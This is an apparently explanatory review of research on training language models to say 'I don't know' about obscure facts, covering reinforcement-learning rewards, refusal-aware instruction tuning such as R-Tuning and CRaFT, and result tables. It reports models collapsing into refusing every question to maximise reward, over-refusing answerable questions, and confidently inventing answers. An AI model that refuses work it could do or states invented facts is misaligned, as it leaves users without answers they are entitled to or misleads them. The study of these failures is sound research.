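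In another variant, Wei and colleagues tried to identify before training which questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and, if none was correct, rewarded the model for abstaining. This improved results with the plain right-or-wrong reward but made them slightly worse with the ternary reward. The researchers attribute the decline to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. GRPO avoids the problem because it draws new samples at every step.

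None of the four test sets selects questions for obscurity. The nearest equivalent is a subset of CRAG on which almost no method gave a correct answer. Even with retrieved documents, the right-or-wrong model got nearly all of these questions wrong, whereas the ternary model declined 84.5% and got 15.5% wrong. Because the models could answer almost none of these questions, the subset can't show whether a model declines too often. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ternary model showed little sign of declining too often. It declined only 2.7% of problems and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training.

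### Full credit for abstention

Chen and colleagues' method, Binary RAR ("retrieval-augmented reward"), uses a separate model, Qwen3-32B, to compare each whole response with documents from the web. The response gets a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1.

The researchers continued training two finished reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on factual requests from real chat logs. They tested the models on PopQA with a prompt that told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Together with the published error rates, these figures imply the following results per 1,000 questions.

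| Qwen3-8B on PopQA | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Binary RAR | 204 | 712 | 84 |
| After Binary RAR | 180 | 268 | 552 |

After training, the model gave about 24 fewer right answers and 444 fewer wrong ones. The paper's abstract reports this as 44.4% fewer errors, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative drop is 62%. When the prompt required an answer, the model scored 20.6% after training and 20.2% before, so it had not lost the facts that it now gave less often.

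Qwen3-8B did not learn to decline every question under this reward, even though abstaining always earns full marks and no answer can do better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's starting point and to a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have shifted. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training and could both answer questions and express uncertainty. The smallest change that raises its reward is to keep its correct answers and replace its wrong ones with abstentions.

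GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. If every response is either correct or an abstention, all of them earn 1 and none has an advantage. The reward therefore favours abstention only on questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

However, the penalty seems too weak to prevent collapse by itself. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, gets it wrong 39% of the time and declines it 1% of the time. Declining it every time would raise the average reward from 0.61 to 1, a gain of 0.39. The KL divergence would be ln(100), or about 4.6, so the penalty would be only about 0.005 with the β of 0.001 that the researchers used for Qwen3-8B. The stated objective therefore favors always declining a question that the model usually answers correctly.

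Training probably ended before the model fully adapted to the reward. Chen and colleagues stopped a run if its score on any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%. The PopQA results fit this explanation, since the finished model still got 60% of its attempts wrong, which a fully adapted model would not do. In a separate comparison, β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative replies, and 0.003 prevented them. The main runs used the lower value for the 8B model and the higher one for the 4B model, so the β needed to prevent such replies may depend on the model.

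The reward is less reliable for obscure entities. The checker looks for contradictions, so an invented birthday earns 1 if none of the retrieved documents mentions the real one. Chen and colleagues dropped training requests for which they found fewer than three documents, which makes checking more reliable but also excludes many of the least-known subjects. The model must therefore have learned to abstain mostly on better-documented subjects, and this behavior carried over to PopQA.

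This is still the most direct evidence among these studies that reinforcement learning can raise abstention on little-known facts. However, the published rate covers PopQA as a whole, so it doesn't show whether abstention rises as subjects become more obscure. The trained model also still answers too often if each wrong answer loses one point. Under that rule it would score −88 per 1,000 questions, which is much better than the −508 it would have scored before this training but worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question.

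The model became more selective in longer responses. Its biographies averaged 13.6 factual claims after training, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.6, down from 8.8).

### Raising the penalty or the reward for abstaining

*Honesty over Accuracy* trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for wrong answers. The training questions were Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out which of five to seven people always lie and which always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and declined 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

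The model could have earned more reward without collapsing. A model that always abstains earns 0, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.559 per puzzle even with 20 points deducted for each error. The model probably collapsed because a penalty of 20 sets the threshold at 95%, which it couldn't reach early in training, so abstaining earned more. Once it only abstained, every response in a group earned the same reward, so it had no signal to start answering again. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed too. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300.

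The paper repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from the MATH competition set. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and abstention rose from near zero to 34.4%. Correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%, so the model lost roughly three correct answers for each wrong one it avoided. With a penalty of 1, the model got 87.6% correct and 6.25% wrong.

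Training a separate model for each level of risk is inconvenient, so the researchers also trained a single model with a penalty that varied by question and was stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate models. The weak response to stated penalties seen in frontier models therefore largely persisted, even in a model trained to follow them.

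A model can also abstain on a puzzle because one attempt at reasoning failed. When the researchers repeated a puzzle after each abstention, up to 64 times, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 increased its share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Asking again is unlikely to help with a birthday the model never learned, because it can't work out the date by reasoning.

Jha and colleagues kept the penalty at 1 and changed the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell in the table lists the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

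| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Abstention rose with the reward in both models, but Granite went from rarely declining to almost always declining when the threshold moved from 37.5% to 50%. Its accuracy without the fifth option was 46.8%, between those two thresholds. A model that couldn't tell which questions it was likely to get right would behave this way, answering everything while the threshold was below its average accuracy and nothing once the threshold was above it. Granite could tell to some extent, since it was right on about 70% of the few questions it still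 attempted at a threshold of 50%. Qwen, with an accuracy of 67.5%, still answered most questions at a threshold of 65%.

The same reward can therefore make one model moderately cautious and another refuse almost every question. On a dataset like PopQA, where models of this size answer about a fifth of the questions correctly, even a low threshold could lead to near-total refusal unless the model can distinguish the questions it would answer correctly from the rest.

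Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, including those behind their claim that moderate rewards reduce errors without a large loss of accuracy. With a reward of 0, Qwen got about the same share of questions wrong as before training (27.0% against 27.3%), and the share it got right fell by about 10 points.

The researchers also found a case in which the reward had no effect on abstention. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, and it never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and at that rate only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. The researchers got around this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know". After reinforcement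 learning with a reward of −0.5, that model declined 39% of the problems but answered only 35% correctly, compared with 66% for the model that never abstained.

### Charging for needless abstention

Another way to prevent blanket refusal is to penalise abstention on questions that have an answer. Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) did this in *Abstain-R1* with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. After supervised training on examples of abstention, they used GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Most of the rewards depended on whether the problem had an answer.

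| Response | Question with an answer | Question without one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", correctly explaining what is missing | −1 | 1 |

On the test set, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% before any of this training. It declined 20.4% of answerable ones, up from 18.8%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The original model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so the training mainly changed which questions it declined.

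Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model declined more unanswerable questions (82.4%), but it also declined 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy dropped to 46.1%. When unanswerable questions were left out of training, accuracy on answerable questions rose to 67.5%, the highest of any version, but the model declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. This is the hallucination tax again, in a different model trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

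The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions encourages models to guess about obscure entities. Zhai and colleagues define an unanswerable question as one that lacks necessary information, rests on a false premise or concerns something nobody knows. A question about a real painter's birthday has an answer, so under these rewards an invented date earns 0 and an honest "I don't know" loses a point. If 70% of questions are answerable, a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would maximize its reward by never abstaining, because the penalties for abstaining on answerable questions would outweigh the credit for abstaining on unanswerable ones.

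Penalising abstention makes sense for school maths, where a model that declines a solvable problem has usually given up too early. For questions that depend on memory, the trainer would need to penalise abstention only when the model could have answered, which requires estimating what the model knows.

### When the instruction is missing

Most of these experiments told the model that it could abstain. Song and colleagues added a line to every question asking the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and the prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* also allowed or requested this. People rarely add such a line when they ask a chatbot about a minor painter.

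Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining and no penalty for errors. The training data included trivia questions and maths problems, and a quarter of the maths problems were unanswerable. On SimpleQA, the model's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of questions, while its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The small reward led to so much abstention because the model had been right on under 4% of its attempts, well below the 10% at which answering gives the same expected reward as abstaining. After training, it was right on about 12% of its attempts. On the easier TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

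Another model, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, became more cautious before it became more accurate. Its training curves on TriviaQA show the error rate dropping steeply in the first 40 steps while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy began to rise only after the error rate had levelled off.

In a separate experiment, the researchers put the instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts and removed it from every test prompt. The model declined none of the unanswerable questions, so its accuracy on them dropped to zero. Training on some prompts without the instruction had not taught it to abstain without being told to.

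The exploration problem that Jha and colleagues encountered may explain this. A model that rarely abstains by default produces almost no abstentions for the reward to reinforce unless the prompt includes the instruction, so training would strengthen abstention only as a response to the instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They report the result only for unanswerable questions, so it may not hold as strongly for obscure facts. Their reward also barely favoured abstention over error, and a larger difference might have strengthened the habit of abstaining.

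They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that comes before a user's messages. A company can do this in its own chatbot, but someone who downloads the trained model and asks about a minor painter without that instruction may get an invented birthday.

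## How does refusal-aware instruction tuning teach a model to say it does not know?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it. Instruction tuning doesn't have this limit because developers can write the phrase into the training responses. They have to choose which questions get that response, and the right choice differs from model to model. Kang and colleagues' control experiment showed that random labels don't work, so refusal-aware instruction tuning first tests the model and then relabels the questions it gets wrong.

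### The R-Tuning procedure

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gave refusal-aware instruction tuning its name. The method starts with a base model and a set of questions with known answers. One of the paper's example questions is where Blaine Willenborg was born. The answer is Miami, but a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way said New York. The table shows what happens to this question at each step, assuming that it is in the training set and that the base model also answers New York.

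| Step | What the researchers do | The Willenborg question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | Ask the base model each training question once | The model answers "New York" |
| 2. Split | Put questions with right answers in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set | The question goes into the uncertain set |
| 3. Label | Write out the correct answer, add a question about certainty, and end with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" | The training text gives Miami and ends with "I am unsure" |
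| 4. Fine-tune | Train on both sets, applying the loss to the answer and the statement of certainty | The model learns to doubt its answer to questions like this one |
| 5. Test | Let the model answer a new question, then ask about certainty and have it complete "I am" | The model may name a wrong city, but "unsure" marks the answer as unreliable |

The certainty question is "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" Zhang and colleagues get a finer measure than "sure" or "unsure" by combining the probability of the certainty statement with the probability of the answer.

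Step 3 still trains the model to state that Willenborg was born in Miami, a fact it doesn't know. Schulman warned about this mismatch, although here the model also learns to express doubt. A second version of the method avoids the mismatch by replacing the answer with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known." A model trained on such data replied that Willenborg's birthplace was not known. It also said it did not know what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, whereas the ordinary fine-tuned model answered music instead of physics.

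Zhang and colleagues prefer to keep the answers, because replacing them with refusals throws away correct labels and leaves the model unable to give both an answer and its level of certainty. But only the replacement version abstains in the usual sense. The main version answers every question, and software or the user must discard the answers marked "unsure".

### Splitting questions without checking the answers

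Zhang and colleagues also tried splitting the questions by how much the model's answers vary. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed the entropy

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten samples that give answer a. If the model says New York four times, Chicago three times, Los Angeles twice and Miami once, u is about 1.28. If all ten answers agree, u is 0. The half of the questions with the highest entropy gets "I am unsure", and the rest gets "I am sure".

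This split needs no answer key, though the training text still includes the correct answers. It has two weaknesses for obscure entities. If a model answers "New York" all ten times, the entropy is 0, so the Willenborg question would be labelled "sure" even if that answer is wrong. The method also marks exactly half the questions as uncertain, whether the model answers 10% or 90% of them correctly.

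### What R-Tuning changed

The researchers fine-tuned three 2023 models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. In their single-task tests, they trained on either ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of, or MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained on questions from half of the subjects in each set, then tested on other questions from those subjects and on questions from the remaining subjects. For ParaRel, this gave 5,575 training questions, 5,584 test questions from the same subjects and 13,974 from new ones.

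The main measure is average precision (AP). It is calculated by ranking a model's answers by confidence, finding the share of correct answers among those ranked at or above each correct answer, and averaging those shares. If two of four answers are correct and the model ranks them first and second, AP is 100%. If it ranks them third and fourth, AP is about 42%.

R-Tuning had a higher average precision (AP) than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 single-task comparisons. The gaps were under half a point on familiar ParaRel subjects, where both methods scored about 93%. The largest gaps were for the 13B model, which scored 77.3% with R-Tuning and 64.1% with ordinary fine-tuning on new ParaRel subjects, and 68.9% and 51.9% on familiar MMLU subjects. The entropy version beat standard R-Tuning in all six ParaRel comparisons but only two of the six on MMLU.

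AP measures how well a model ranks its answers, so it doesn't show how many questions the model declines. The replacement version provides that information. Each cell below gives, as percentages, the base model's accuracy on all questions, the share of questions the trained model attempted (its coverage), and the trained model's accuracy on those attempts.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
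|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 36 / 45 / 83 | 38 / 44 / 86 | 42 / 44 / 87 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30 / 41 / 44 | 34 / 28 / 70 | 34 / 30 / 76 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 21 / 6 / 22 | 27 / 10 / 46 | 41 / 43 / 57 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 25 / 2 / 25 | 31 / 13 / 56 | 48 / 48 / 67 |

The researchers relabelled every training question the base model got wrong with an admission of ignorance, so the share of questions that kept their answers roughly equals the base model's accuracy on familiar subjects. After training, the 13B model answered close to that share of questions on both datasets. But on MMLU, where about 79% of the 3B model's training questions would have been relabelled, the trained model declined 94% of questions on familiar subjects and 98% on new ones. The 3B base model's accuracy was no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it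 had little basis for telling the two sets of training questions apart and mostly gave the more common response.

For every 1,000 ParaRel questions on new subjects, the 13B replacement model gave about 230 right answers and 72 wrong ones. An ordinarily fine-tuned model gave 418 right and 582 wrong. The replacement model gave 510 fewer wrong answers but also 188 fewer right ones, partly because it refused some questions needlessly.

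### Other ways to decide what a model knows

Several teams soon developed related methods. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten answers per question instead of one. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used similar checks to build preference data, a method called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a "knowledge probing" step that starts from the pretraining text.

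| Method | When a question counts as known | Training response when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | The model's one answer is right | Correct answer plus "I am unsure", or an admission of ignorance |
| R-Tuning, entropy version | Its ten answers vary less than those to half of the questions | Correct answer plus "I am unsure" |
| Yang and colleagues, "Absolute" | At least one answer in ten is right | An apology for being unable to answer |
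| Cheng and colleagues | All ten answers are right | A fixed sentence saying that the question is beyond the model's knowledge |
| Xu and colleagues, with an answer key | At least one sampled answer is right | A refusal, preferred to a wrong answer |
| Llama 3 | The sampled answers are not consistently wrong | A refusal written by Llama 3 |

For knowledge probing, Meta's researchers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. They sampled Llama 3's answers and had the model judge them against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal for the training data. Because the questions come from text the model has already seen, they can cover subjects as obscure as any in that text, and a wrong answer means the model failed to retain or recall the fact.

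Yang and colleagues also tested Multisample, which turns each of the ten sampled answers into its own training example. If nine are right and one is wrong, the training data gets nine correct answers and one "I don't know". Training pushes the model's chance of declining toward the share of its sampled answers that were wrong. In the tests, the model always gave its most likely response, so it should have declined a question roughly when more than half of its sampled answers were wrong. This cut-off is closer to one half than to the Absolute method's one in ten.

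To avoid relying on raters who can't check facts, Xu and colleagues compared the model's answers with known ones. If every sampled answer was correct, they ranked a correct answer above a refusal. If every answer was wrong, they ranked a refusal above a wrong answer. If the answers were mixed, they ranked a correct one above a wrong one. For questions without an answer key, they preferred an answer when more than half of the samples agreed and a refusal when fewer did.

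They tested whether ordinary reward models favour a guess over an honest refusal. They trained one reward model only on general preference data and tested it on school maths questions that the language model always got wrong. It scored the refusal above the wrong answer in only 27.3% of pairs. After further training on the new preference data, a reward model chose the refusal in 64.9% of pairs. But on questions the language model always got right, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored above a refusal fell from 95.0% to 70.6%. Because the test used maths questions, it doesn't show how often a reward model would choose an invented birthday over a refusal.

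Xu and colleagues then used the new reward model to train Llama 2-Chat 7B with PPO. After training, the model answered 18.1% of TriviaQA questions wrongly, down from 38.8%, and 50.1% correctly, down from 58.9%. It declined 31.8%, up from 2.3%.

### How the threshold for "known" sets coverage

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, write the common labelling rule in a general form. If μ is the share of a model's answers that are correct and τ is the chosen threshold, then

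training response = original answer if μ ≥ τ, "I don't know" if μ < τ

They also point out that this labelling can make a model decline questions it could have answered.

The choice of τ matters most for facts the model only partly knows. The table shows how often each rule would label a question about such a fact as known, assuming that the sampled answers are independent and equally likely to be correct.

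| Chance that one answer is correct | One answer, must be right | At least 1 of 10 right | At least 5 of 10 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 15% | about 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | about 100% | about 100% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | about 100% | about 100% | 90% |

If a model correctly names a minor painter's nationality nine times out of ten, the strictest rule would still label the question "I don't know" about two-thirds of the time. The loosest rule would usually keep the answer to a question the model gets right only one time in ten.

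The published shares of questions labeled unknown reflect this difference. Yang and colleagues required one correct answer in ten to count a question as known, which left about 25% of their TriviaQA training questions unknown to Llama 2-Chat 13B. Cheng and colleagues required ten out of ten, which left 55% of the TriviaQA test questions unknown to the 7B version.

The trained models also differed in how many questions they attempted. Cheng and colleagues' figures show that their trained 13B model attempted 41% of the TriviaQA test questions. Yang and colleagues' results imply that the same starting model, trained with the Absolute method, attempted at least about 80%. The two studies also differed in training set size, prompts and scoring, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by varying the threshold within one setup. As they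 raised it, the proportion of "I don't know" labels grew, and the trained model gave fewer correct answers and declined more often.

The claim that the stricter models are more truthful relies on a measure that depends on the threshold. The measure counts a refusal as truthful whenever the question is labeled "unknown", so at the strictest setting a model gets credit for declining a question it answers correctly nine times out of ten. Raising the threshold therefore also raises the score of a model that declines every question.

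The labels also have to come from the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on its own labels, it attempted 35% of questions. It attempted only 22% with labels based on what Mistral 7B could answer, and 11% with labels based on what Baichuan 2 7B could answer. Many of the other models' labels were refusals for questions that Llama 2-Chat 7B could answer.

A developer can also put the threshold in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues combined datasets made with ten thresholds, plus one containing only refusals, and began each question with a number from 0 to 1, using lower numbers for stricter thresholds. The resulting model behaved much like separate models trained at each setting. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, however, a single model trained with stated penalties adjusted its abstention far less than separately trained models did. Training on examples labelled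 for each setting may therefore teach a model to follow a stated threshold better than varying the reward does, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

### Does learned abstention carry over to other subjects?

Zhang and colleagues describe declining as a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of five datasets and evaluated them on a sixth, HaluEval-QA. R-Tuning's AP was higher than ordinary fine-tuning's by 1.7 points for the 3B model, 1.0 for the 7B and 4.6 for the 13B. This is weak evidence about obscure facts, because HaluEval-QA supplies a passage of relevant information with each question, and three of the five training datasets also supply passages.

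The ParaRel results are better evidence because those questions depend on recall. On new subjects, the base 13B model correctly answered 34% of all questions and 69% of those that the replacement model later attempted. The replacement model was therefore selecting questions on which the base model already did well. This selection was weaker at 3B, where the figures were 30% and 47%.

R-Tuning also greatly increased refusals of questions that have no answer. The NEC test asks about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called Leogoteo. The 13B model declined 98% of these questions after R-Tuning, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. A high refusal rate on invented entities doesn't by itself show whether a model recognises them as unfamiliar or declines most questions. Results from Cheng and colleagues give some evidence that general caution plays a part. Before supervised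 training, their model declined 92% of questions about artificial entities when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. Training raised this to 98%.

Yang and colleagues tested for both kinds of error. They trained models on TriviaQA, then asked them 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the models could not have known about, and 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly.

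| Method | Declined unknown papers | Declined familiar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 28.9% | 1.5% |
| Absolute | 34.2% | 8.0% |
| Confidence stated as a number | 87.3% | 5.1% |
| Confidence stated in words | 79.9% | 3.6% |
| Multisample | 86.2% | 9.4% |

The two confidence methods use the same known and unknown labels as the Absolute method and differ only in adding a statement such as "I'm about 90% confident" to the answers for known questions. The threshold is therefore not the only influence on coverage. Seeing degrees of confidence during training seems to help a model apply what it learned to new questions. However, the test used questions at the two extremes, and most obscure facts about real people fall between them.

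Other results suggest that a model trained to decline some questions can decline more questions of another kind without getting better at choosing which ones to decline. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on arithmetic questions with preferred answers and refusals. The model then declined about 80% of school maths problems, up from 54%, but its accuracy on those it attempted barely changed (23.2%, up from 22.6%). Their reinforcement learning method did better on the same problems, but its training had included school maths questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

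Cheng and colleagues report good transfer from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where their models reached truthful rates between 65% and 72%. But a model that declined every query would have scored 75%, because that share of the queries counted as unknown at their strict threshold. On TriviaQA, declining every question would have scored only 55%, well below the 75% to 79% that the trained models reached.

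In their 2024 survey, Wen and colleagues note this disagreement and cite, against the meta-skill claim, a study by Feng and colleagues whose appendix reports that abstention-aware tuning struggles to generalise across subjects and models. The results may conflict partly because the studies test different kinds of transfer. Moving from one set of factual questions to another relies on the same signal, whether the model can recall a fact. Moving from arithmetic to word problems, or from recall to reading a supplied passage, requires a different judgement. Training on other factual questions therefore seems more likely to transfer to obscure people and places than training on maths.

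### Later versions and little-known subjects

Newer work replaces the sharp division between known and unknown with finer measurements. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets the target confidence for a question equal to the model's accuracy on it, which it estimates as

target confidence ≈ number of correct answers ÷ k

where k is the number of sampled answers. The model learns a number instead of a fixed decision, so a developer could choose the threshold for declining afterwards. The estimate is rough when k is small. For a question the model gets right half the time, the typical sampling error is about 16 percentage points with ten answers and about 3 points with 256, the number that Wei and colleagues sampled for their labels in *TruthRL*.

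Becker and colleagues rewrite instruction data to apply the same approach to single claims within longer responses. Their WildHalu comparison is the closest test of this approach on little-known subjects, and the model trained only on known claims declined to answer about the most entities.

The founding studies did not test their models on PopQA or group questions by the popularity of the subject, but R-Tuning's results suggest what might happen if developers built the training labels from PopQA questions. Qwen3-8B answers about 20% of PopQA questions correctly, so labelling each question by whether the model gets it right in one attempt would put "I don't know" on about 80% of the training data. That is almost the same share as for OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, where the trained model declined nearly everything.

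The comparison may be too pessimistic. OpenLLaMA-3B was only guessing among four options, whereas a correct open-ended answer about an obscure person usually requires some knowledge. Qwen3-8B also became more accurate on the PopQA questions it attempted after Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning, so it could partly distinguish the questions it could answer correctly. Developers could reduce the risk of near-total refusal by adding questions about better-known subjects to the training data, which would lower the share of "I don't know" labels.

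## Why do models trained to abstain also decline questions they could answer?

Refusal-aware instruction tuning reduces wrong answers, but it also makes models decline questions they used to answer correctly, a problem called over-refusal or over-abstention. Zhu, Ma and colleagues cite figures from Cheng and colleagues, whose model answered 45.05% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training and 28.57% after. On Natural Questions, the share fell from 24.65% to 15.93%. The starting shares match the shares of questions that Cheng and colleagues counted as known, meaning the model answered them correctly ten times out of ten. The training therefore seems to have stopped the model from correctly answering more than a third of the questions it had answered most reliably.

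Zhu, Ma and colleagues attribute these refusals to two problems with the training labels, static conflict and dynamic conflict, and propose a method called CRaFT to remove both.

### Static conflict

Suppose two minor nineteenth-century painters, one Danish and one Norwegian, have similar Scandinavian names that each appeared a few times in a model's pretraining data. Asked for their nationalities, the model answers "Danish" for both. Plain relabelling, which checks only whether an answer is right, keeps "Danish" as the label for the first painter and assigns "I don't know" to the second. The two questions get opposite labels even though the model's internal representations of them are almost identical.

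If the model can't tell the questions about the two painters apart, it can't learn a rule that fits both labels. Training instead pushes it toward the mix of labels it has seen for similar questions, as in the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues described. It then gives both questions the more common label. In Zhu, Ma and colleagues' experiments, four out of five training examples had the label "I don't know", so the model would probably decline both questions.

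Two facts that a model knows equally well can still get opposite labels when several answers are sampled per question. Suppose the model has an even chance of naming each of two painters' nationalities correctly, and a question counts as known if at least five of ten sampled answers are right. Each question then has a 62% chance of counting as known, so the two questions get opposite labels 47% of the time.

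To measure the conflict, the researchers compared the vectors that the model's last layer computes for each question. They paired every question labelled "I don't know" with the most similar question that kept its answer, and counted the pair as a conflict if the cosine similarity was above a threshold. Plain relabelling produced many conflicts across models and datasets, even at a threshold of 0.97 (a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction).

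Their remedy is to consider certainty as well as correctness. For open-ended questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning between the model's ten sampled answers. They argue that certainty changes smoothly from one question to a similar one, whereas correctness can jump. This argument is shaky because the probability of the right answer also changes smoothly with the question's representation, and they derive its gradient. Correctness jumps because a threshold is applied to that probability, and a threshold on certainty would cause a jump too. A more likely reason certainty helps is that the method leaves out questions in the middle of the range, where similar questions would fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

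### Dynamic conflict

Fine-tuning can also change which questions a model answers correctly. Suppose the model called the Norwegian painter Danish before training, so the label for that question is "I don't know". Practice on other short questions might make the model better at recalling facts it already held, so that partway through training it could answer "Norwegian". Because the label hasn't changed, training then teaches the model to decline a question it can now answer.

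Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3 8B Instruct a short round of "rehearsal" training on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. Before rehearsal, the model gave the right option less than a 50% probability on 5,175 MMLU questions. After rehearsal on 1,000 questions, that probability had risen for 69% of the 5,175.

The effect was much smaller on questions that require recall without answer options. On TriviaQA, the model initially answered 42,457 questions correctly less than half the time. It improved on only 12% of these, or 23% after rehearsal on 8,000 questions. Any increase counted, however small, so the model may still have answered many of the improved questions wrong most of the time. On MMLU, rehearsal may instead have made the model's probabilities less extreme, raising low ones and lowering high ones, without improving its knowledge. Among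 MMLU questions where the right option started at 50% or above, its probability rose for only 13%.

### How CRaFT filters the training data

CRaFT uses the rehearsal to find questions whose labels are likely to go out of date. It then discards the rehearsed model and fine-tunes the original one on the filtered data.

| Model's sampled answers | Change after rehearsal | Certainty | What CRaFT does |
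|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Any | High | Keeps the answer |
| Mostly right | Any | Low | Leaves the question out |
| Mostly wrong | Right more often | Any | Leaves the question out |
| Mostly wrong | Right less often | Low | Writes "I don't know" |
| Mostly wrong | Right less often | High | Leaves the question out |

Two of these choices matter for obscure entities. The choice in the last row excludes questions to which the model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time, so the model gets no direct training to doubt those answers.

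The other problem concerns questions the model always gets wrong. The published algorithm assigns the answer "I don't know" only if the share of right answers fell after rehearsal, and a share of zero can't fall. Read literally, it would discard every question the model got wrong ten times out of ten, including many about obscure people. A figure caption in the same paper describes a looser rule that discards only questions whose share of right answers rose, and the researchers may have used that rule.

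The table gives their results on open-ended questions after training on TriviaQA. Each cell lists the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the models declined the remaining questions. "Prompt only" means the original model with an instruction to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know.

| Model and test | Prompt only | Plain relabelling | Certainty filter only | Rehearsal filter only | CRaFT (both) |
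|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 37.0 / 21.7 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 45.2 / 20.5 | 38.5 / 15.7 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 20.8 / 38.6 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 21.2 / 38.8 | 14.6 / 22.1 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 53.9 / 20.8 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 49.1 / 18.0 | 43.0 / 11.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.1 / 38.6 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 22.3 / 41.6 | 15.8 / 23.5 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

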